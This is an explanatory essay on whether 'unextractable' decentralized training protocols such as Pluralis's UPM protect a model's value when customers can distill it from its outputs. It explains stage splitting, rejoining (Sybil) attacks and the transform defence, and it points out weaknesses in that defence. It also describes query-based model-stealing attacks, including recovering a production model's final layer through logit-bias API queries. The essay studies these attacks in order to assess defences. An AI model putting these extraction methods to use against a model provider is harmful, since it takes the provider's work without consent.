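# What unextractable training protocols protect when a model can be copied through its outputs

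## Models that many parties train and anyone can query

In decentralized training, many parties train one neural network together on their own computers, which communicate over the ordinary internet. The protocol is the rules and software that coordinate this work, and the participants are the parties that contribute computers. Some projects also require that no participant can ever assemble the model's complete, working weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. They call such a model unextractable. Pluralis Research, a laboratory that Alexander Long founded, develops unextractable models so that participants can sell access to a model that none of them can take a copy of. However, customers, who only send questions to the finished model and receive answers, can train a second model on those answers. Engineers call this distillation, and it raises the question of how much protection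 withholding the weights provides.

### Weights, activations and logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new lists to the next layer. The numbers in the tables are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. The architecture specifies the calculations and their order. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model on their own machines without permission.

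After the last layer the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all tokens j.

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Customers who receive logits as well as text can see how the model scored the other tokens, not only which one was picked.

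### Splitting a model into stages

Training usually starts from random weights. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that actually came next. Low probabilities produce a high loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was. For every weight, the computer then calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

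A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes before training adds its own records, and no single graphics processor holds that much. Engineers therefore cut the model into stages, blocks of consecutive layers, and give each stage to a different machine. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, a paper that also appears in the 2025 proceedings of the NeurIPS conference, write the split as

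X(i) = f(i)(X(i−1); θ(i)), for i = 1, …, S,

where S is the number of stages, θ(i) the weights of stage i, X(0) the input and X(i) the activations that stage i passes on. In the forward pass, each machine receives X(i−1), computes X(i) and sends it to the next. The last machine computes the loss. In the backward pass, each machine receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its own output. From that, and from the activations it has already seen, it computes the gradients for its own weights and the gradient to send back to the machine before it. No machine needs the weights of any other stage.

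One example is Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained over the internet. According to *Agora* (2026), the technical report on the run, the team divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, with six layers in each of the first and last stages and four in each of the other five. Pluralis Research reports that the model has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens, with 330 contributor nodes taking part. According to its *What is Agora?*, each device hosts one stage, and several devices hold copies of the same stage so that training continues if one drops out.

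The messages between stages are large. In an example from Long and colleagues, a small model of about a billion weights processes a batch of 4 texts of 1,024 tokens each, with 2,048 numbers per token. Each message then holds 8.4 million numbers, or about 34 megabytes at four bytes per number, and takes more than a second to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Datacentre links are orders of magnitude faster. Slow links are one reason most decentralized projects long preferred to give every party a whole copy of the model and have the parties average their updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that the largest models trained over the internet, including Pluralis's 8B model, had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4.

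Extraction is trivial if every participant holds a whole copy of the model. Splitting the model into stages held by different participants makes extraction harder, though a participant who leaves and rejoins many times may collect the stages one by one. The Unextractable Protocol Model (UPM) of Long and colleagues keeps changing the weights so that stages collected at different times do not fit together.

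### Why the participants do not get the weights

A protocol for training very large models has to pay for computing, as Long (2024) argued from the record of volunteer networks in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computers for protein simulations, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculating speed) in March 2020. Meta had announced plans to own 350,000 H100 processors by the end of 2024, with a theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin, which pays its miners, drew some 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about seventy times what Meta's processors would draw at full power. Mining hardware cannot train neural networks, so the comparison is evidence of how much equipment people will supply if paid, but it gives little indication of how much of that equipment would be suitable for training.

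Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, proposed paying contributors with ownership of the model. Participants earn credentials in proportion to the computation they contribute, and the model answers only when someone presents a credential. Customers buy credentials from participants. When a customer spends one, the protocol absorbs it and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell it again. Long rejected paying a fixed rate per unit of computation, partly because somebody would have to raise the whole sum in advance and partly because contributors on a fixed rate have no stake in whether the model turns out well.

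This scheme earns money only from queries after training, so it fails if the full weights leak. Suppose customers pay the protocol $3 per million tokens, of which $2 covers the cost of running scattered computers and $1 repays the trainers. A participant who obtains the full weights could run the model in one datacentre for $1 and charge $1.50. Customers would move, and the trainers would get nothing. The copier can charge less because it has no training costs to recover and because centralized serving is cheaper, as Long expects.

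Besides undercutting, someone who holds the weights could use the model privately or store it at lower numerical precision to make it even cheaper to run, as Long (2025) points out in *A Third Path*. Long's underlying view is that "the value of a model is in its weight set." Withholding the weights is meant to provide what economists call excludability, the power to deny a product to people who do not pay.

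There is also a safety reason to keep the weights inside the protocol, since people with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Long argues that if the weights never leave the protocol, any change to the model has to pass through the participants' shared governance.

The commercial case may have a weak point. Long and colleagues define the product as the ability to query the model, and they hold that its value depends largely on the model's capability, meaning how well it performs on tasks. If there is another affordable way to get that capability, this conflicts with the claim that the value lies in the weights.

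### A student that learns from answers

Suppose a company wants a cheap model that solves school algebra problems. It writes 50,000 problems, sends each one to a strong model as an ordinary paying customer, and saves the worked solutions. Then it trains a small model on the pairs. For each problem, the small model assigns a probability to each next token of the saved solution, and training adjusts its weights to make those tokens more likely. This is the training procedure described above, with the strong model's solutions in place of text from the web. If it works, the small model can solve problems that were not among the 50,000. The strong model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The company never obtains the teacher's weights, and the student may have a different architecture and far fewer layers.

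Logits would give the company more information than the text does. Where the teacher wrote "4", it may have given "4" a probability of 85% and "−4" a probability of 10%. The text contains only the "4", but a student trained on the probabilities also learns that "−4" was the most likely wrong answer.

Researchers first used distillation to compress their own large networks into smaller ones. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes it as an industry standard that smaller companies use to build specialized or smaller models. Distillation becomes a way to copy a model when the teacher model belongs to someone else who has not agreed to it.

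### The argument against withholding

The case that unextractable protocols protect less than they promise runs as follows.

1. The protocol earns money only if customers can query the model.
2. The model's outputs carry enough information to train a comparable model.
3. Training a comparable model in this way costs much less than the original training did.
4. The protocol cannot prevent it.

Therefore withholding the weights does not withhold the capability.

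No single source seems to make this whole case against unextractable protocols, so the version here combines claims from separate sources. Long comes closest. In 2024, before the UPM construction was published, he described extraction from a protocol as "a more complex variant of the model distillation problem", more complex because the attacker may also hold some of the weights. The later UPM paper addresses the weights that attackers hold. It cites earlier work on copying models through their public interfaces but sets that threat aside because Long and colleagues are concerned with attackers who take part in the training.

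The premise about revenue (1) comes from the protocol's designers, since paid queries are the product. It is less settled what a query has to reveal, and a protocol might return text alone or text with logits. A participant who helps serve the model also sees activations that no customer sees, and the same party can be both participant and customer. Distillation from each of these positions therefore has to be considered separately.

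Research on model extraction gives general support to the claim that outputs carry enough information (2). *Robust Privacy* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that an adversary can approximate a deployed model without access to its parameters, by querying it and training a student on its predictions. But "approximate" covers a wide range. A student could match the teacher on algebra and fail at everything else, or score equally well on a test while making different mistakes. Testing the claim therefore requires defining a comparable model, then finding out how much of a teacher's capability students have acquired.

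The cost premise (3) needs a rule for which costs to count. The company in the algebra example pays for the answers and for the student's training. It may also start from published weights that somebody else paid to train, and leaving out that earlier cost makes the copy look much cheaper. Long and colleagues offer a measure, the excludability ratio, which is the compute needed to obtain an equivalent model divided by the compute needed to train the original. The ratio for a customer who distills has to be found by experiment, and it may differ between copying a narrow skill and copying the whole range of a large model.

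The first three premises also apply to companies that sell access to private models, so the dispute specific to protocols is about prevention (4). Long notes that these companies combine private weights with software and licence measures against distillation. He presents unextractable models as the decentralized counterpart, but unextractability reproduces only the private weights. Hostile distillation is hard for anyone to detect because its methods also have benign uses, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft architecture for protecting models from extraction, does not claim universal prevention, because people who may lawfully collect ordinary responses can still train on them. A protocol with tradable credentials and no owner may also have no way to identify its customers, and there is no company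 behind it to close an account or bring a lawsuit. Long and colleagues suggest that participants could jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce usage policies, but whether they could do so against distillation remains an open question.

The conclusion is only about capability. None of the four premises implies that a customer gets the original weights, and a student that solves the same problems is still a different network. Its maker can inspect and retrain it at will, while the original stays inside the protocol. Even if all four premises hold, they leave open how valuable the original weights, and the power to modify them, remain once such a student exists.

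## What unextractable means and how the weights are kept apart

Pluralis first defined "unextractable" by whether anyone can obtain a model they can use outside the protocol, and later by whether any participant can obtain the weights. A customer who trains a student model on the original model's answers may end up with a usable model, which would violate the earlier definition, but cannot obtain the weights this way.

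### Two definitions

Long's earlier definition, in the December 2024 paper on decentralized frontier risk, requires that no actor or group of actors can "extract a usable version of the model" without using more compute than training it from scratch would take. For the UPM, Long and colleagues require that "a full weight set is never available to any one participant."

The 2024 definition's "any actor" includes customers. The UPM definition's "any one participant" excludes them and, read literally, also excludes participants who pool what they hold. The UPM paper does analyse such coalitions, so the literal reading is probably too narrow. Under the 2024 definition, an attacker who gets the model using 50% of the original compute has defeated the protocol, but one who uses 110% has not. The UPM definition depends only on whether a participant has the weights, regardless of the compute used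 to get them.

The biggest difference between the definitions is that the 2024 one refers to "a usable version of the model" and the UPM one to "a full weight set". Suppose a customer distills a 32-layer model into an 8-layer student for a tenth of the original compute, and the student does the customer's work just as well. The student contains none of the original weights, so the UPM definition still holds. Whether the 2024 definition holds depends on what counts as a version. A narrow reading covers only the same network, perhaps stored at lower precision, which excludes the student, while a broad reading covers anything that can replace the model. Long's concern about undercutting supports the broad reading, since a good enough student could undercut the protocol just as a leaked copy could.

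Long seems to have treated the two ideas as one. Shortly after the first definition, he lists as a defining property of these models that "the full weight set can never be extracted from the protocol." But withholding the weights only stops people from getting a usable version if they have no other cheap way to get one.

The definitions can also give different results without distillation. A participant who collects 19 of a model's 20 stages and trains a replacement for the last one never has the full weight set, but may end up with a working model. Long and colleagues recognise this case, which is one reason they also measure the cost of an equivalent model (the excludability ratio). An attacker might also hold a value for every weight without having a working model, because the values come from different times. The UPM is designed to create this situation, so "a full weight set" has to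 mean weights that work together.

The UPM paper sets aside attacks by customers, so its experiments give no evidence about what a customer can do. The attacks that Long and colleagues cite include copying translation models by imitating their outputs, and a 2024 attack in which Carlini and colleagues used a limited number of queries to recover a projection layer, the last table of weights before the logits.

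### An attacker who keeps rejoining

Suppose a model has S stages and the protocol keeps R copies of each, making R × S places to fill. Participants offer C machines, more than there are places, and the protocol assigns machines to places at random. An attacker controls a small fraction p of the machines, too few to hold every stage at once. But the attacker can save the weights of the stage they receive, leave, and rejoin under a new name to try for a different stage. This use of many false identities is a Sybil attack.

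Without further protection, patience is enough. Once training has finished the weights no longer change, so stages saved months apart still fit together. Long and colleagues calculate the attacker's chance of seeing every stage within T time steps as

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S.

The inner expression is the probability that the attacker has held a particular stage at least once. It is raised to the power S because the attacker needs all S stages.

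For example, if p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20, the attacker owns 20 machines in a pool of 20,000. The exact formula gives them about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having every stage after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, which take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each, the chance is 99.9%. After a million steps it is practically 1. The approximation only works while pRT is small. For a million steps, pRT is 10,000 and the approximation gives 10^80, which is impossible for a probability.

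The calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that the protocol reassigns machines at every step. A real protocol could let machines keep their stages and make switching slow. That would delay the attacker, but the attacker would still have plenty of time if people pay to use the model for years.

### Changing the weights without changing the model

The UPM makes stages from different times incompatible. Suppose one stage finishes by multiplying its activations by a table of weights V, and the next stage begins by multiplying them by a table U. Only the product of V and U affects the model's answers. A random invertible table T, multiplied by its inverse T⁻¹, changes nothing, so

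V·U = V·(T·T⁻¹)·U = (V·T)·(T⁻¹·U).

The participants can therefore replace V with V·T and U with T⁻¹·U without affecting any answer. This happens at every boundary between stages, at regular intervals:

1. The machine that holds the earlier stage draws a random T and calculates its inverse.
2. It sends them to the machine that holds the next stage.
3. The first machine multiplies T into V, and the second multiplies T⁻¹ into U.
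4. Both machines delete T and its inverse.

Each new transform goes on top of the previous ones, and nobody ever removes the old ones. Single numbers can stand in for the tables. Start with V = 2 and U = 3, and apply the transforms 5, 0.5 and 4:

| Step | Transform | V | U | V × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |

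The product UV is always 6. Suppose an attacker controls the first stage at step 1 and saves V = 10, then controls the second stage at step 3 and saves U = 0.3. Their product is 3 instead of 6, so the attacker's copy of the model gives wrong answers.

To repair it, the attacker needs the product of the transforms applied between the two visits, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Here the bridge matrix is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and using it gives 10 × 2 × 0.3 = 6. The attacker saw the 4 because they were in the second stage when it arrived, but they were away when the 0.5 was applied. If they had saved V at step 2 and U at step 3, they would have needed only the 4, which they saw. The protocol therefore makes rejoining machines wait two steps.

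If each transform were a single number, an attacker could try values until the answers made sense. In a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token, each transform is a table of 4.2 million numbers, which is too many to guess this way. The saved weights do not narrow the search, because any guess at the bridge is consistent with some possible set of original weights.

Two parts of a language model need special treatment. Many models rescale each token's activations to a standard size before a layer uses them, and a general transform would change that size. The UPM stores an extra matrix inside this step to cancel the effect. Transformer layers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The input has the transforms of the previous boundary but must have those of the next one when it leaves the stage, so the stage stores a matrix that depends on both boundaries.

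The skip connections matter a great deal for security because they require an attacker to have one copy of a stage that fits both the stage before it and the stage after it. Without them, the attacker could save a separate copy to fit each side and then combine the two.

### The chance of a matching set

With the transforms in place, Long and colleagues reason that the attacker needs every stage within three consecutive steps, because they can only convert weights to the step before or after. They put the chance of managing this at some point during T steps at approximately

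(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

For the same attacker as before, with a million steps, this is 10^6 × 0.03^20, or about 3.5 × 10^−25. At 30 seconds each, a million steps take about 347 days. Without skip connections, the attacker could expect around 900 chances to match each pair of neighbouring stages in that time, and would almost certainly get the whole model.

The protection depends heavily on p, the attacker's share of the machines, and R, the number of copies of each stage. Long and colleagues consider it strong as long as 3pR is below about 0.2. The attacker's share must therefore stay below roughly 0.7% with 10 copies of each stage, and below 0.07% with 100. The paper treats both a 1% share and 100 copies as realistic, but together they break the scheme. By the exact formula, the attacker then has a 37% chance of holding all 20 stages in any given three-step window. Although Long and colleagues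 describe their assumption as an honest majority, an attacker with a far smaller share could succeed if there are many replicas. The protocol needs replicas to serve more customers and survive dropouts, but adding them weakens the protection.

The joining rules help prevent an attacker from switching stages. Each machine keeps the stage it first receives, and new machines wait in a queue, where those that have waited longest go first. An attacker who leaves to get a different stage would probably have to wait behind other machines or, if the queue is short, get the same place back.

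However, the calculation seems to have a gap. It counts what an attacker learns at separate moments, but a machine that stays in a stage receives every transform at both of the stage's boundaries. The machine is supposed to delete them, but a dishonest owner could keep them. In the example above, an attacker who held the second stage from step 1 to step 3 would know all three transforms and could connect V = 10 to U = 0.3. An attacker with two machines could then work along the model. One machine stays in place and records transforms while the other leaves and rejoins until it lands in the next stage, and then they swap roles. The joining rules would slow this attack down, perhaps by a lot, but the formula does not account for it.

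### Working out the bridge from activations

An attacker might also calculate the bridge from the activations that pass through their machines. If the same text goes through the model at two different times, the activations at a boundary differ only by the bridge:

X(later) = X(earlier) · bridge.

If each activation is a single number, and an activation of 10 at step 1 becomes 20 at step 3, the bridge is 2. With 2,048 numbers per token, the attacker needs activations from at least 2,048 tokens, which two texts of moderate length could supply. Long and colleagues accept that this would give the attacker the model at almost no cost.

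The paper considers this attack impractical because the same text is very unlikely to reach the attacker's machines twice. An attacker who also held an earlier stage could send identical fake activations through the model each time, but the protocol could compare them with the activations from other copies of that stage and expel the attacker. The paper argues for these defences but does not test them.

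The first defence looks weak against a participant who is also a customer. The participant could send the same prompts at both times, repeating them until the protocol happened to route them through the participant's own machines. Long and colleagues do not discuss this attack, which would be simplest after training, when the weights under the transforms stay fixed.

### Does the model still work?

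Multiplying weights thousands of times adds rounding error. The error grows exponentially with the number of transforms if they stretch some directions more than others, but only linearly if they just rotate or reflect. Long and colleagues therefore mainly use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, and draw them so that every orthogonal matrix is equally likely.

To test the effect on a finished model, they applied up to 10,000 transforms to each of two openly available models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how far the predicted probabilities moved and how the perplexity changed on text from WikiText. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones.

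At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, which operators often prefer because it saves memory, errors built up until the models were useless. The solution was to keep a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, apply the transforms to that copy, and reload a rounded version each time, which kept both models stable at every precision. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days of service. The paper's error estimate grows in proportion to the number of transforms, so it would still be small after a million.

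For Llama 3.2 1B, with a batch of 4 texts of 1,024 tokens each and a transform every 30 seconds, the paper reports these overheads:

- about 3% more time per query
- about 0.1% more data sent between machines
- about 10% more graphics memory

Generating and applying a transform took 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2% of the interval. Most of the 3% presumably comes from the extra matrices that every query passes through.

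Training is harder to protect because the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps records of past gradients that must be transformed along with the weights. Orthogonal transforms change gradients in the same way as weights, so an optimizer that stores only an average of past gradients can convert its records. AdamW, which is widely used, also stores an average of squared gradients, which can't be converted because squaring removes the signs. Long and colleagues used a different optimizer, Muon.

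Three sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million weights, were trained on 1.9 billion tokens of web text. With orthogonal transforms applied every half a million tokens, the final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without any transforms. Transforms that stretched the activations substantially gave losses above 5. Protection added 1.6% to the training time.

All of these experiments ran on a single machine that simulated the participants. They show that the transforms leave the models intact, but real network delays and attacks that use timing or other indirect signals remain untested.

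### Repairing mismatched stages by training

An attacker with a complete but mismatched set of stages could try to fix the mismatch with further training. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, treating every layer as a separate stage and taking each from a different time. They ran the test both on Meta's released weights and on weights they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. At first the mismatched models had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. The team then trained them on FineWeb and compared the compute used with what a model starting from random weights needed to reach the same perplexity.

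The mismatched models needed at least about 60% of the compute to reach a perplexity of 20, close to the 19 of Meta's original, and at least about 80% to reach 17. The stolen weights therefore saved the attacker a smaller share of the compute when the target was harder to reach.

Even so, an attacker who had collected every stage would get a usable model for 60% of the cost of training it, so the construction does not meet the 2024 definition. Long and colleagues apply a looser standard and expect that any attack that needs more than about a tenth of the original compute would still be out of reach for most attackers. That seems reasonable for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is much less reassuring for one that cost a few thousand.

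The 60% figure also depends on the attack tested, which retrained the mismatched weights. Each stage is still correct internally, so an attacker could instead freeze those weights and train only the missing transformation at each boundary between stages. That would be 4.2 million parameters per boundary, out of about a billion in the whole model. The paper does not report this test. If it worked with much less data, the 60% figure would overstate what repair requires.

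### What Pluralis has run

Pluralis has trained models with separate stages in public, but its account of the largest run, Pluralis-8B, does not include the transforms. *Agora* claims that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the outside contributors, but apparently not of Pluralis. For the first 5,000 steps, only Pluralis's machines took part. After that, the company ran 8 machines in the first stage, 16 in the last and 4 in each of the five between them. It also saved copies of the stages to cloud storage every 500 steps. Pluralis could therefore have assembled the complete model at any time. The team acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and says its goal is a protocol without a central operator.

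The main obstacle to contributors copying the whole model was that Pluralis only admitted them to the five middle stages, a much simpler barrier than a random matrix. None of them could host the first and last stages, which together held 12 of the 32 layers. Within the middle stages, a contributor could have saved each stage they hosted. Admission depended on things like memory, network speed and type of graphics card, and didn't require secure hardware that hides a computation from the machine's owner. Rejoining was common, and of the 208 computers that got in at least once, 106 got in again later. Most of them presumably had ordinary reasons, but the UPM is meant to make rejoining harmless.

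*Agora* presents the UPM as an extension of this setup, but its training procedure has no step that transforms the weights, and it uses AdamW, the optimizer that the UPM paper avoids. The compression of activations might also need redesigning. To save bandwidth, the Pluralis-8B stages compressed their activations about a hundredfold by keeping them in a small, fixed set of directions that all stages knew. UPM transforms change those directions at every boundary. The transforms could perhaps work inside the smaller set, but then the bridges would also be much smaller, and an attacker would need far fewer activations to calculate them.

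Pluralis Research also lists Node0-7.5B, run in September 2025 with 36.6 billion tokens, and Pluralis-13B, run in September 2026 with 62.4 billion. The second was a systems test in which machines passed activations directly to one another instead of through central coordinating machines. Pluralis does not say in the list whether the public can download the finished weights from any of its three runs. It says it aims for models that a network of participants trains, serves and owns. Serving a withheld model to paying customers would be the real test of unextractability, but none of the three training runs attempted it.

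Pluralis does not keep the weights apart in every project. Its *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which volunteers' computers help improve an existing model. Each Mac downloads all 8.3 billion weights when it joins, and again every several minutes as they change.

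## Exact weights, identical behaviour and comparable capability

A customer who wants to copy an unextractable model could try to get its exact weights, a model that gives the same output on every input, or a model that does certain tasks about as well. The UPM directly protects only the weights.

### What a copier can aim for

Much of the research on copying models through queries goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues. They attacked cloud services that let people train a model and, in some cases, charge others for its predictions. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which turns d input numbers x into a probability:

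p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

The model has d weights w and an offset β, so a copier needs to find d + 1 numbers. For an input x, the service returns a probability p that satisfies ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough. With a single input number, suppose the service returns 0.731 for x = 0 and 0.953 for x = 1. Then ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1 and 3, so β = 1 and w = 2. An attack of this type copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service in 650 queries and 70 seconds. When services returned only the predicted class, copying still worked but took up to 100 times as many queries.

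A copier of a logistic regression gets the weights, the behaviour and the capability all at once. With neural networks it is possible to get one without the others, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, therefore defined four separate goals. If O is the original model and Ô the copy:

- exact extraction means that Ô has the same architecture and the same weights as O
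- functionally equivalent extraction means that Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x
- fidelity extraction maximizes the probability that Ô and O give the same answer, for inputs from a chosen distribution
- task accuracy extraction maximizes the probability that Ô gives the correct answer on a chosen task, whatever O would have answered

Identical behaviour, or functional equivalence, means that two language models give the same probabilities for the next token after every possible text. Fidelity is a weaker version that covers only some kinds of input. Comparable capability corresponds to task accuracy, with the added requirement that the copy's score is close enough to the original's for a buyer to accept it. Anyone who claims that two models have comparable capability therefore has to specify the tasks and the acceptable gap.

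Unless the teacher is perfect, a copier has to choose between reproducing its mistakes and correcting them. Suppose the teacher answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A student that repeats all 100 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A student that gives the same 90 correct answers and corrects 5 of the teacher's 10 mistakes has 95% accuracy but at most 95% fidelity.

### Many sets of weights for one function

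Different weights can produce exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a change g to the weights θ a functional symmetry if

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x.

A neuron might multiply its input by 2, replace negative results with 0, and pass the result on through a weight of 3. An input of 4 then gives 8 and then 24. With weights of 10 and 0.6 instead, it gives 40 and then 24 again. Multiplying the first weight by any positive number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of weights are equivalent. Reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged, and a layer of 10 neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

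Attention, the part of a language model that mixes in information from earlier tokens, has similar symmetries. It multiplies two tables of weights, the query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output. Many current models mark each token's position by rotating its queries and keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these rotary encodings greatly reduce the range of equivalent weights. But according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rescaling still leaves the output unchanged, so even these models have infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

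No number of queries can distinguish between sets of weights that give the same output for every input, so Jagielski and colleagues treat exact extraction as a theoretical extreme and functional equivalence as the most a copier could learn from outputs alone.

The UPM's transforms are symmetries of this kind, so its exact weights at one step are no more useful than those at any other. An attacker with a matching set from last month would have the whole model, even though every weight in the protocol's current copy might be different.

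Equivalent weights are not interchangeable for further training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model whose output is a × b. One version has a = b = 1 and another has a = 10 and b = 0.1, so both output 1. The optimizer Adam moves every weight by the same amount in its first step. If it lowers each by 0.1, the first version outputs 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second outputs 9.9 × 0 = 0.

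Kim also tested this on a language model with 123.8 million weights by rescaling its matrices partway through training. The edit barely changed the loss when training resumed, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher. Rebalancing the matrices during the rest of the training removed almost all of this difference, so someone with a working set of weights can fix the problem. Kim proved that standard optimizers have this problem with rescaling, but the proof doesn't cover the orthogonal transforms that Long and colleagues mainly use.

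### Why a large model is harder to copy than a small one

In the scalar example from the UPM, V × U is always 6. A customer who sends in 1 gets back 6, and can then build a model with a single weight of 6 that behaves identically on every input, without ever learning V or U. If this worked for large models, withholding the weights would be pointless.

It works in the example because the customer knows that the model only multiplies, which leaves one unknown. A large language model has billions of weights and applies many nonlinear steps, so its answer to one prompt is little help in predicting its answers to very different ones. A copier also can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

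Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks require an enormous number of queries to copy exactly. If each input number can take p values, they can construct a network with one hidden layer of 3k neurons that requires on the order of p^k queries. The network outputs zero except in a tiny region, which the copier has to find. With p = 256 and k = 10, copying it takes about 10^24 queries. They also prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights available, so no known method is fast in every case.

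These are worst cases, and an ordinary trained model could be much easier to copy. The same team recovered the weights of small networks with one hidden layer, up to symmetries, by finding the inputs at which individual neurons switch on. Later work extended this to deeper networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares each copy with its original on a billion inputs, because a full proof of equivalence is feasible only for small networks. These attacks need very precise outputs, neurons of a particular type, and inputs that the copier can vary continuously. Language models take discrete tokens as input and contain attention layers that the attacks can't handle.

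A theoretical result also favors the copier. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for copying language models in which the past affects the future only through a limited number of quantities. Hidden Markov models, a simple older type of language model, meet this condition. It isn't clear that a large modern model comes close enough to meeting it for the algorithm to be practical.

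The remaining option is to train a student on the original's answers, so that it approximates the original best near the queried inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured a copy's errors both on realistic test data and on inputs chosen at random from all possible inputs. Jagielski and colleagues found a large gap between such measures for students trained to classify small pictures of clothing. The students agreed with their teacher on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 60.2% of random ones. They agreed on 67.1% of pictures with small changes designed to fool the teacher.

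Using the teacher's own starting weights and order of training data raised agreement on pictures of random noise only to 65.7%. Tiny differences in how the graphics processor rounded and ordered its calculations were enough to make the students behave differently. This was a small image model, and few customers would need answers about random noise. Still, the result suggests that where the queries give little guidance, a student's behaviour depends partly on chance differences in its own training.

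### A case where queries did recover weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered weights from commercial language models. They targeted the last layer, which multiplies a list of h numbers by a table W to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h, so the logits can't vary freely.

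Suppose there are three tokens and h = 2, and that three queries return the logits (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (0, 2, 2). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so only two numbers can vary freely, which reveals that h = 2. For a real model, the copier sends more than h random prompts and counts how many of the returned logit vectors are linearly independent.

The same answers also reveal W, but only up to an unknown table G, because

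W·g = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g),

where g is the list of numbers that enters the layer. This is the same trick that the UPM uses at its boundaries. It also isn't something that more queries would fix. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical behaviour have final activations that match only up to an invertible transformation of this kind, possibly with a constant shift.

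OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens instead of all the logits, but it let customers add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. If a reference token has a logit of 5 and another token has 2, a bonus of 10 raises the second to 12. Their log-probabilities then differ by 7, and subtracting the bonus gives the original difference of −3. Each query can do this for four tokens, so a copier can work through the whole vocabulary.

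With OpenAI's permission, the team extracted the last layers of two smaller OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after correcting for G, and OpenAI confirmed that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The team also found h for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but did not publish the values. They estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 and chose not to do it.

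The last layer is a small part of a model. In a 7-billion-weight Llama model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and h = 4,096, it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. The attack works because the layer is a plain multiplication whose results are almost directly visible. Everything before it passes through nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer on its own and left open whether attacks like theirs are more dangerous than distillation. Distillation currently looks like the greater threat to a protocol, since the last layer can't answer questions without the rest of the model.

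The UPM transforms wouldn't prevent this attack, because they don't change the logits. A participant who serves the last stage already has the layer. A protocol could stop customers from using the attack by returning only text and not letting them adjust the logits. Hiding the log-probabilities alone is not enough, since Carlini and colleagues could still recover each logit accurately with about four queries as long as they could add bonuses to the logits.

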